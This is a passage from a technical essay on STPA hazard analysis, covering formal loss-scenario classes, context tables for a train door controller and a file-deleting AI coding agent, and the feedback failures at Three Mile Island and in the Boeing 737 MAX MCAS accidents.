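The controller may also wrongly believe that the aircraft is still in the air. The handbook's reasons include wheels that slide on a film of water without spinning up, a filter that delays the speed signal, and a crosswind landing in which the sensors disagree about whether the aircraft has touched down. Leveson and Thomas insist that a scenario must explain why the feedback is inadequate. "The touchdown signal does not arrive" is incomplete, because a designer cannot prevent the problem without knowing the reason. They also warn against only listing causes such as "sensor failure", because this makes it easy to overlook combinations of causes.

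### Thomas's formal scheme

Finding scenarios in this way depends a good deal on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sets out a more formal procedure with four classes of scenario and fixed wording for each. The table applies these classes to Mars Polar Lander, where the unsafe control action is shutting down the engines while the lander is in the air.

| Class | Scenario for Mars Polar Lander |
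|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the controller sends the shutdown command |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The lander is in the air, but the touchdown input does not show this |
| 3. Unsafe control execution | The controller does not send the shutdown command, but the lander receives one |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The lander receives no shutdown command, but the engines stop anyway |

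The four classes cover every case. If the engines stop in the air and the lander received no command to stop them, the scenario is class 4. If the lander received a command that the controller did not send, it is class 3. If the controller sent the command, its information was either adequate (class 1) or inadequate (class 2). The same reasoning works for commands that are missing, badly timed or of the wrong length, so each command has 16 basic scenarios to check.

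Only the classes are complete in this way. Analysts still have to find the causes within each one, usually by questioning people who know the system. In a real project that Thomas describes, the experts took less than 15 minutes to suggest causes for one class.

Analysts first write the broad scenarios and consider broad solutions, such as a mechanical lock that keeps the engines running until the lander has physically landed. They then work out detailed causes and look for solutions to those. This order lets a team change the design before it has all the details, and a change that removes a whole class of scenarios may save the team from analysing every cause.

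Possible causes in class 1 include a flawed process model, a flawed control algorithm, a wrong idea of the controller's responsibilities, and a second input that conflicts with the correct one. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) also treats updating the process model as an action that can go wrong in the same four ways as a control action. The table pairs each kind of faulty update with the feedback fault Thomas matches to it, and adds an example.

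| Fault in updating the model | Matching fault in the feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not update its model, or keeps a default value | Feedback is missing | The *Herald*'s captain continues to think the doors are shut |
| The controller updates its model wrongly | Feedback is incorrect | Schiaparelli's software calculates an attitude that is wrong by 165 degrees |
| The update comes too late or too early | Feedback is delayed or comes too early | A pilot avoids the place where a storm was 20 minutes ago |
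| Updates stop too soon or continue too long | Feedback stops too soon or continues too long | A thermostat uses the noon temperature all afternoon because its sensor has failed |

The Titan/Centaur error does not fit this table well, because the software updated its model on time and from correct measurements but interpreted them wrongly. Thomas covers this with a separate question about how the controller interprets its inputs. An analyst using his scheme would put the loss in class 1 and might ask what happens if a filter constant is wrong, but could find the typing error itself only by checking the actual tape.

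Thomas puts the Mars Polar Lander accident in class 2, unsafe feedback, whereas Leveson describes it as a misinterpretation. Both descriptions are defensible, since the sensor met its specification but the software wrongly treated its signal as a touchdown. The choice between them matters less because Thomas does not limit the solutions for a class to the part of the loop where the problem appears. For this accident he suggests a different type of sensor, as well as software that ignores very short signals or does not monitor the touchdown signal until a set point in the descent.

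The evidence that the formal scheme works better than the older, less structured search is encouraging but weak. Thomas lists more than a dozen applications since 2016, in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software. He says each found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, including catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already been certified. But he gives no counts and no comparison with a second team that spent the same time using another method. Almost any fresh analysis of a complex system might find something new, and many of the applications are theses and workshop presentations from MIT, where Thomas works. He acknowledges that the scheme takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to use.

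## Which facts must a controller's model contain?

Analysts have to decide what a controller's model should contain before they can ask how it might be wrong. In STPA, each fact a controller must track is a process model variable with a set of possible values, such as whether the aircraft is on the ground (yes, no or unknown). Analysts can find the variables by starting from the controller's responsibilities or from the situations in which its commands would be dangerous. The two methods can give different lists, so it is worth trying both.

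### From responsibilities to feedback

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the first route with the unit that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, which includes the autobrake. They list what the unit and the crew must do, then identify the information each needs to do it and the feedback that could provide that information.

| Responsibility | What the controller must know | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
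| Brake unit: apply the brakes when the crew asks | The crew is asking for braking | Brake pedal |
| Brake unit: pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds and a unit that senses the aircraft's own motion |
| Brake unit: brake automatically after landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff | The aircraft has landed, or the crew has abandoned the takeoff | Switches that detect weight on the wheels, and the angle of the throttle levers |
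| Crew: switch the brake unit off if it malfunctions | The brake unit is malfunctioning | Fault signal from the brake unit |

Engineers can do this before they choose any sensors. If they cannot fill in the last column, the design has a gap. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had to know whether the bow doors were shut before he sailed, and the last column of his row would have been empty.

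Leveson and Thomas offer their table as examples, and it is incomplete. It omits whether the crew has armed the autobrake and whether the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed, although their unsafe control actions for the autobrake elsewhere in the handbook depend on both facts. An analyst who considered only the responsibilities could miss them.

### Contexts state facts, not beliefs

The second route starts from the unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas write each one in five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the command, the context, and a link to the hazards. Their example is "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff", where BSCU is the brake unit. The linked hazards include slowing down after the aircraft passes the speed at which the crew must decide whether to stop.

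The context is "during a normal takeoff", which is a fact about the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas give an incorrect version in which the autobrake brakes when it "incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". As in the thermostat example, this version mixes the action with one of its possible causes.

The mistake also causes trouble at the next step, when engineers reverse each unsafe control action to get a constraint. The correct version becomes "the autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff", which they can test. The incorrect version becomes "the autobrake must not brake when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing", which no controller can follow because it would have to know that its own belief was false.

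Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argues that a controller must recognise a hazardous context to avoid it. Its process model must therefore contain at least the variables and values in all of its hazardous contexts. If braking is dangerous during a normal takeoff, the autobrake needs a variable that distinguishes a normal takeoff from a landing. Engineers can also check a finished design for context variables that the controller does not track.

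Thomas's rule works only if the contexts are precise. In his example, a space station's robotic arm captures a visiting vehicle "too early". That phrase gives a designer little to work with, whereas "while the vehicle's thrusters are on" identifies a variable and suggests ways to prevent the error.

### The train door

Thomas's procedure for finding hazardous contexts is to list the variables, write out every combination of their values, and judge each combination. He calls the result a context table. His main example is a controller that opens and closes the doors of a train, and he starts from three hazards:

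- **H-1.** The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- **H-2.** The doors open when the train is moving or not in a station.
- **H-3.** Passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

H-1 gives the variable "doorway" (clear or with a person in it). H-2 gives the train's motion (moving or stopped) and its position (at a platform or not). H-3 gives "emergency" (yes or no). These four variables have two values each, so there are 16 combinations.

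For each combination, the analyst asks whether giving the command "open doors" would be hazardous, and then whether withholding it would be. Thomas uses a separate table for each question. The table below combines his answers, and its last column shows how many of the 16 combinations each row covers.

| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | If the controller opens the doors | If it does not | Combinations |
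|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | Hazardous (H-2) | Not hazardous | 8 |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | Not hazardous, unless too late (H-3) | Hazardous (H-3) | 4 |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | Either | Hazardous (H-2) | Not hazardous | 2 |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | Person in it | Not hazardous | Hazardous (H-1) | 1 |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | Clear | Not hazardous | Not hazardous | 1 |

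Combinations can share a row when changing a variable's value doesn't change the answers. If the train is moving, for example, neither answer depends on the other three variables, so eight combinations become one row. Thomas marks the last row as not hazardous, even though passengers at a platform expect the doors to open, because none of the three hazards covers inconvenience. An analyst who counted delay as a loss would get a different answer.

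The table also gives the door controller's safety rule. The controller must open the doors if the train is stopped and there is an emergency, or if the train is stopped at a platform and someone is in the doorway. It must not open them if the train is moving, or if it is stopped away from a platform with no emergency. The other commands (close, stop opening and stop closing) need their own tables.

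Some of Thomas's answers are judgements that do not follow from the hazards alone. Keeping the doors shut during a fire on a moving train seems to cause H-3, because passengers cannot get out, but Thomas marks it as not hazardous. In an earlier report with the same title, Thomas (2012) states that this assumes passengers can move to the next car. If the train had no connecting doors, opening the outer doors and keeping them shut would both be hazardous.

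Thomas's formal method checks for contexts in which both giving and withholding a command are hazardous. No rule for that command can be safe in such a context, so engineers have to change something else. For a fire on a moving train, he suggests adding a passage between cars and making the brakes apply automatically, so that the train soon stops and the doors can open.

Merging table rows can hide a judgement of this kind. In 2012, Thomas used a single row for a train stopped away from a platform with no emergency, whether or not someone was in the doorway. In 2013, he split the row and asked whether it is better to free a person caught in the doors or to keep the doors shut so the person does not fall out. He chose to keep them shut and alert a crew member. The answer in the table stayed the same, but splitting the row showed the design needed an alert. It seems better to judge each combination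 before merging rows.

### Keeping the table manageable

If there are k variables with m values each, the full table has m^k rows. Ten variables with two values each give 1,024 rows. Most variables also need the value "unknown", for instance after a sensor fails. With three values each, the same ten variables give 59,049 rows.

Thomas describes several ways to reduce the work besides merging rows:

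- **Broader variables.** His "emergency" covers anything that requires evacuation, so fire, smoke and toxic gas do not need separate columns.
- **Fewer values.** A train's speed can be any number, but the door controller only needs to know whether it is zero. The values must still cover every possibility. "Open" and "closed" may look like a complete set for a door, but they leave out a door that is partly open.
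- **Rules.** An engineer can write "opening the doors while the train is moving causes H-2", and software can use this one rule to fill in eight of the 16 rows. The software can also find rows that no rule covers and rules that contradict each other. Thomas reports that a few rules have been enough for tables with hundreds of rows.
- **Generated detail.** Engineers judge a small table of facts and then define each fact in terms of sensor readings. For example, the doorway is blocked if something interrupts a light beam across it or pushes against the door. Software uses these definitions to produce the detailed table and then simplifies it.

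The last method needs care because it replaces facts with readings. Thomas's detailed table for the train door has ten inputs, including three speed sensors, and treats the train as moving if any of the three shows movement. In one row, a train is at a platform with toxic gas on board, and two speed sensors show that it is stopped while the third shows movement. The table classifies keeping the doors shut as not hazardous. This is right if the train is moving, but if the third sensor is faulty, the passengers are trapped with the gas. Thomas acknowledges that a controller may infer the facts wrongly from its inputs, and that engineers may discover this only by analysing the inputs in detail.

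Software can do most of the routine work in Thomas's method by listing every combination of values for the variables it is given. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *XSTAMPP 2.0* describes a tool whose XSTPA plug-in implements Thomas's context tables. Such tools also prevent slips, but engineers still have to supply the variables, judge whether each combination is hazardous, and remove the harmless ones.

### The variable nobody thought of

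A context table can be complete only for the variables it includes. An analyst of the train door who considers only ordinary station stops might list two variables, motion and position. All four rows of the table for withholding the "open doors" command would then look safe. The doors should stay shut when the train is moving or away from a platform, and keeping them shut when it is stopped at a platform only delays passengers. The analyst would miss the cases where a person is caught in the doors or passengers cannot escape an emergency, because the table has no "doorway" or "emergency" variable.

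Thomas's nuclear example shows the same problem. Closing a valve on a reactor's main steam line can isolate the steam generator if there is a leak, but it also removes one of the ways of cooling the reactor. His table has three variables for possible leaks and a fourth for whether the backup cooling and other support systems are adequate. An analyst who omitted the fourth and assumed that the support systems were adequate would see closing the valve as hazardous in only one of eight rows, the one with no leak. When the support systems are inadequate, Thomas marks closing it as hazardous in all eight.

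In *An STPA Primer* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2013), Leveson writes that Thomas's procedure finds every unsafe control action for the conditions considered, but that engineers may omit an important condition or misjudge a row. She thinks omission is the less likely error, but gives no data for this. Omission may be the more harmful error, because a reviewer is less likely to notice a missing variable than a doubtful answer.

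There is better evidence that the procedure finds missing combinations, though this evidence does not show that it finds missing variables. When Leveson's group applied the procedure to tables they had made without it, they "invariably found missing entries". According to Thomas, early applications of STPA did not include commands that last too long, and its developers added them in 2011 after his procedure found new hazardous control actions.

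Thomas suggests finding variables by breaking down each hazard. For a machine that treats tumours with a beam of protons, one hazard is irradiating a part of the patient that the beam must not hit. This gives two variables, the area the machine is about to irradiate and the area it must avoid. The first depends on the patient's position and the beam's target, and the patient's position depends on where the table is and where the patient is on it. The analyst keeps asking what determines each variable, which is easier than naming every relevant fact at once.

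This still depends on the analyst. Thomas's small train door table has no variable for which side of the train the platform is on. If a command can open the doors on either side or both, opening them when the train is stopped at a platform is not always safe, because passengers might step out onto the tracks. His detailed table includes separate sensors for a platform on the left and on the right, so working through the inputs can reveal a variable that the broader analysis left out.

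It is unclear how closely two analysts would agree on the variables for the same system. The comparisons in *An STPA Primer* are mostly between STPA and other methods. In one, a single person using STPA found 175 hazardous scenarios for a medical device in two weeks, while a team using an older method had found 75 in a year. This doesn't show whether a second person using STPA would have found the same 175. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, lists "Less dependence on who is doing the analysis" among the benefits of his formal scheme for loss scenarios, which suggests that he considers this dependence a problem. A direct test would have several teams independently list the variables for the same system, then compare their lists.

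### A coding agent that can delete files

The same method can be applied to an AI coding agent, a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. Suppose the agent can delete files, and the analyst begins with three hazards:

- **H-1.** Someone loses work that they want to keep, and no copy exists.
- **H-2.** A service that people rely on lacks a file that it needs.
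- **H-3.** People who should not see a password can read it.

One unsafe control action is "the agent deletes a file that someone wants to keep and that has no copy". The agent might do this because it confused two folders, but that cause belongs in a loss scenario. The three hazards give four variables.

| Variable | Hazard | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to keep the contents | H-1 | The user's answer to a question that names the file |
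| A copy of the current contents exists | H-1 | A check of the backups, made after the last change to the file |
| A live service needs the file | H-2 | The service's settings, and a list of the files it has open |
| The file exposes a password | H-3 | The file's contents and access permissions |

With yes-or-no values there are 16 combinations. Deleting the file is hazardous in ten of them: the eight where a live service needs the file, and two where no service needs it but someone wants the contents and there is no copy. Leaving the file in place is hazardous in the eight where the file exposes a password.

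In five combinations, both deleting the file and leaving it in place are hazardous. For example, a live service may read its password from a file that outsiders can also read. Deleting the file stops the service, and leaving it in place exposes the password. A more accurate model would not solve this, because the agent needs a different action, such as restricting access to the file and changing the password.

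The designer must also decide how the agent treats the value "unknown". For the first three variables, the agent can assume the dangerous answer, which is that someone wants the file, no copy exists and a service needs it. For the fourth, assuming that every unread file exposes a password would give the agent a reason to delete them all, so it should read the file or ask the user instead.

The list can still omit a necessary variable if the hazards behind it are incomplete. For example, the table classes deletion as safe for a file that nobody wants, that no service needs and that has no copy, even if the company has a legal duty to keep it. None of the three hazards mentions records that the law requires, so checking the combinations more carefully would not reveal the missing variable.

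## What happens when a display reports the command instead of the result?

A controller often knows what it told a device to do but has no measurement of what the device did. The commanded state and the actual state usually agree, so people easily mistake a display of one for a display of the other. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the two differed for more than two hours on 28 March 1979. The operators believed a valve was shut while the Unit 2 reactor lost cooling water through it, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls this the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, although the small release of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

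### What the light measured

Pumps at the plant sent hot water from the reactor through steam generators, where it heated water in a separate circuit. High pressure kept the reactor's water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controlled this pressure. The relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high and was meant to close when it fell. If the valve stuck open, operators could shut a second valve, the block valve, between it and the tank.

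Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds and the pressure fell. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

A control panel light showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

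The light had been installed about a year earlier, after the same valve stuck open in another incident. Someone had evidently recognised that operators needed to know the valve's position, but the new light did not measure it. Measuring it was possible, since another Pennsylvania reactor, Beaver Valley Unit 1, already had switches on the stems of its relief valves that showed whether each valve was open or shut.

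### What the operators did to the cooling water

Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which added about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

He did this because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators had been trained not to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water. Without steam in the pressurizer, the pressure is harder to control and the system may be damaged. Frederick later testified that the rising level had made him think too much water was being injected.

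The control room had no instrument showing the water level in the reactor vessel. The NRC explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so an instrument seemed unnecessary. The staff assumed that enough water in the pressurizer meant enough over the core.

That assumption failed when the pressure dropped so low that the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose while the system as a whole was losing water. The operators responded by draining more water. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres), more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the relief valve and the drain line.

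Shortly after 5 a.m., the pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared damage and had turned them all off by 5:41. The top of the core was soon above the water and overheated.

The operators' process model therefore had the wrong position for the valve and the wrong relation between the pressurizer level and the water over the core. Both errors were necessary for the accident. The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the injection. Shutting the block valve early would also have prevented the damage. The operators shut it at 6:22, but they did not restart strong injection for almost another hour. The reason for this delay is unknown, but they may still have trusted the pressurizer level after the leak had stopped.

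### Why other evidence did not correct them

The pipe that carried steam away from the relief valve had a temperature sensor. One emergency procedure listed 200 °F as the sign of an open valve, and another called for shutting the block valve at 130 °F. But the relief valve or one near it leaked slightly, so the pipe was always hot.

| Pipe temperature | Significance |
|---|---|
| 130 °F (54 °C) | One procedure requires operators to shut the block valve |
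| 198 °F to just over 200 °F (92–93 °C) | Readings before the accident, as the shift supervisor described them |
| 200 °F (93 °C) | Another procedure treats the relief valve as open |
| About 230 °F (110 °C) | Reading during the accident, as the shift supervisor remembered it |
| 285 °F (141 °C) | Highest temperature in the accident records |

The President's Commission found that the pipe had been well above 130 °F for weeks and that nobody had shut the block valve. The operators had therefore learned that readings near or above the limits could occur with the relief valve closed. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, also had an innocent explanation for the higher reading, since he knew the relief valve had opened briefly and expected the pipe to take some time to cool. The best clue may have been how long the pipe stayed hot, but nobody had adequately told the operators what temperatures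 to expect after the valve opened.

There were several other signs of a leak. Water from the relief valve flowed into a drain tank, which overflowed into the sump, a pit at the bottom of the reactor building. An alarm reported high water in the sump at 4:11, and a safety disc on the tank burst at 4:15. Frederick learned that the sump held more than six feet of water and confirmed this on the control room computer. He did not know where the water had come from, so he recommended turning off the sump pumps to avoid sending radioactive water out of the building. This was sensible, but it did not lead the crew to the source. Their belief that the relief valve was shut probably made it hard to recognize the valve as the most likely source.

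The control room made it even harder to put the clues together. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. One shift supervisor said that at least 52 alarms were lit even on ordinary days. The alarm printer ran more than an hour late and jammed at one point. The panels showed the pressure and temperature of the reactor's water, but the President's Commission noted that no instrument directly showed that the combination meant the water was boiling.

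The operators also did not know that other crews had faced the same problem. At the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. The operators there also interfered with the emergency injection. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, so the consequences were minor. Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, knew of nine cases of relief valves sticking open at its plants but did not tell its customers. One of its engineers warned 13 months before Three Mile Island that operators needed clearer instructions, but no new instructions followed.

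Other investigations blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but said this did not explain why they turned it down. At Davis-Besse, a different crew made a similar mistake when it saw the same combination of readings, which supports the Commission's view.

It is unclear why the operators eventually shut the block valve. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the supervisor did suggest it, it may have helped that he or she had not spent two hours assuming the relief valve was shut.

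### Failures that a command light cannot show

The light at Three Mile Island depended only on the signal to the valve. The table compares it with a light that depends on the valve's position, assuming both lights work.

| Signal to the valve | Actual position | Command light shows | Position light shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Open | Shut | Open | Shut |
| Close | Shut | Shut | Shut |
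| Close | Open | Shut | Open |

The command light is wrong whenever the valve's position doesn't match the signal. The last row shows what happened at Three Mile Island. The second row, where the valve fails to open when the system needs to release pressure, also happens in practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief at Nuclear Plants* includes the Pilgrim reactor in 2013 among its cases of valves that stayed closed.

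A command light helps find faults in the control system, because it keeps showing "open" if the system never sends the signal to close. But it doesn't show whether the valve itself has stuck. Suppose a relief valve fails to close one time in 50. When the command light shows "shut", the chance that the valve is open is still 1 in 50. With a position light that is wrong one time in 100, a "shut" reading would reduce that chance to about 1 in 5,000, and an "open" reading would raise it to about 67%.

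In ordinary use, operators would hardly notice the difference between the two lights, because the command light would be right 49 times out of 50. Each correct reading would give them another reason to trust it.

### Assuming that an earlier command worked

Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller assumes that its earlier command succeeded, as the autobrake does with its brake command. They consider this flaw especially relevant when no feedback shows whether a command worked. AI agents that run commands on a computer can make the same assumption.

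At Three Mile Island, unlike in the autobrake example, an automatic system rather than the operators had sent the command to close the valve, and the operators had a light that seemed to show the valve's position. Without the light, they would have had to infer the position from the pipe temperature and the drain tank, and they might have treated it as unknown.

The operators made a similar mistake with the emergency supply of water to the steam generators. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running. But a valve in each of the two supply lines was closed, so no water got through. Lights on the panel correctly showed both valves as closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light and the operator missed the other.

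Eight minutes into the accident, Craig Faust, another operator, checked the lights, found that the valves were closed and opened them. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome. The operators corrected this error as soon as one of them looked at the right light, but looking at the relief valve's light would not have revealed that valve's true position.

A command usually takes several steps to produce its result, and each step can fail. For the emergency water supply, the pumps had to start, the valves had to be open, and water had to reach the steam generators. A measurement at one step can miss a failure at a later one. Similarly, a sensor may confirm that an aircraft's brakes are on even though the aircraft isn't slowing down on a wet runway. An analyst therefore has to identify which result matters for safety and how close the controller's feedback comes to measuring it. If the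 feedback doesn't measure that result, the process model needs separate variables for the commanded and actual states, and the actual state should be "unknown" until something measures it.

### The requirement for direct indication

An NRC task force on the lessons of the accident proposed 20 licensing requirements, which the NRC planned to apply to operating plants in two stages over 16 months. One called for control rooms to have either a reliable, direct indication of the position of relief and safety valves or a reliable indication of flow in the pipes beyond them. This became item II.D.3 of the NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980). It applied to every plant with an operating licence and every applicant for one, according to the NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. In *Proposed Rule Related to TMI-2 Requirements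 for Operating License Applications*, Dircks (1981) asked the NRC's commissioners to write the same set of requirements into federal regulations for new applicants.

The letter to plants in the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned* (1980) describes the position display as a diagnostic aid that takes no automatic action. The display's only safety function is to keep the operators' model accurate, but the NRC still wanted rules to ensure that it worked.

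To detect flow through a valve, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) studied sensors similar to microphones, which engineers attach to the outside of the valve or its pipe. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests of six types of valve, in which the noise was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut. Because such a sensor responds to the escaping steam itself, it could detect a leak that a switch on the valve's stem might miss.

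The 1980 requirements also dealt with the operators' other error, their reliance on the pressurizer level. The NRC required an unambiguous indication that the core was not getting enough cooling. The indication had to work whatever the cause, give advance warning, and not be set off by unrelated events. It also had to cover every condition from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. The pressurizer level met none of these criteria at Three Mile Island, where it rose as the reactor lost water.

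Position indicators can fail too. The US Department of Energy warned in a standard on checking equipment (DOE, 1993) that faults in the sensor, signal line or display can make a valve light wrong, and that some such faults had gone unnoticed for a long time. It wanted a second person to check valves on the spot unless radiation or another hazard prevented this. NRC staff were less concerned. In 1985, after the Nuclear Safety Information Center searched a database of event reports at the NRC's request, they concluded that wrong position indications were too infrequent to justify relying only on checks at the valve. However, a database of reported events cannot include errors that nobody has noticed, so the true rate may be higher than the search suggested.

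## Whose models were wrong in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after false sensor readings caused software to push their noses down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In these accidents, the software had a wrong model of the aircraft, the pilots had a wrong model of the software, the manufacturer had a wrong model of the pilots, and the regulator had an outdated model of the design. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the main errors were in the operators' model of the plant.

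### What MCAS did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In 2011, Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sits low, so engineers mounted the engines further forward and higher up, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

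The new engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column become easier to pull, although US rules require a smooth change in force. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, describes the aim in its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

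NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original logic of MCAS. MCAS moved the stabilizer only when the pilots were flying manually, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric stabilizer switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the measured angle was still too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

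### One sensor and no memory

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right throughout. On the Ethiopian flight, the left reading jumped to 74.5° shortly after takeoff, 59.2° higher than the right.

A limit on plausible values might have caught the Ethiopian reading, since an airliner's wing stalls far below 74.5°. It might not have caught the Lion Air reading, because an error of 20° can look like a real approach to a stall. Comparing the two sensors would have caught both errors. The MAX was supposed to have an alert for disagreement between the sensors, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had delivered aircraft on which the alert did not work.

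MCAS also kept no useful record of what had just happened. A pilot's moving the stabilizer back was some evidence that the first movement was wrong, but MCAS treated the correction as the end of one event and the next high reading as the start of another. If the pilot reversed only part of a movement, the next activation started with the nose already too low.

The Lion Air flight recorder shows that after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS did it again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew corrected each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

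### What the pilots knew

The Lion Air pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Earlier 737s had a Speed Trim System that, like MCAS, moved the stabilizer automatically. The Indonesian final report, which the House committee quotes, says that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for Speed Trim's. The captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200, so inexperience is a poor explanation, and their experience may even have made the stabilizer's first movements seem normal.

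The false reading also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, as the aircraft lifted its nose for takeoff, and it made the airspeed and altitude on the captain's side disagree with those on the first officer's side. The pilots had no indication that these symptoms and the stabilizer's movements had a single cause.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. After several activations, the captain used two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. According to the House committee, a third pilot riding in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told them what to do.

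Pilots could therefore survive the fault without knowing about MCAS, as long as they noticed that the stabilizer was moving abnormally. But the captain's entries in the maintenance log listed only the warnings he had seen. He did not mention the stabilizer or the cutout switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful fact about their aircraft. The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, includes both this incomplete entry and the faulty sensor, which a mechanic had installed before that flight. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the Indonesian findings.

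### Boeing's model of the pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", which meant that it should be rare and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The rating determined how much protection the design needed, and it depended on the pilots responding correctly.

Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the tests measured how well pilots dealt with a moving stabilizer without the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude alerts. The table compares Boeing's assumptions with what the NTSB found on the three flights.

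| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise unintended stabilizer movement | All three crews also had a stick shaker and disagreeing instruments to deal with |
| Pilots would immediately adjust the stabilizer to remove any extra force on the column | The Ethiopian captain first did so about 3 seconds after a 9-second movement had ended, and reversed only part of it |
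| Pilots would see continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer | MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, with pauses after each correction |
| Trained crews would follow the memorised procedure | The first Lion Air crew used the cutout switches after several activations, while the second kept correcting with the switches on the control wheel |

Boeing applied these assumptions to all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, but Boeing also had evidence against them. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about this.

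The Ethiopian captain's first correction came about 12 seconds after the stabilizer started to move. This time and the one from the test may not be strictly comparable, since the captain was already pulling on the column, but they suggest that a slow response was foreseeable. The slow test was a good reason to run more tests with the alerts included, although a single test does not show how often pilots would respond slowly.

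Some people at Boeing had a more accurate picture of MCAS than the person who approved it. An engineer raised concerns about its reliance on one sensor in 2015, and employees raised concerns about false readings and repeated activations in 2016. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House committee that when he approved the design, he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

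Boeing also considered and rejected a cockpit light that would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. It would have stayed off in both accidents, because MCAS did activate, but pilots would at least have known from it that MCAS existed.

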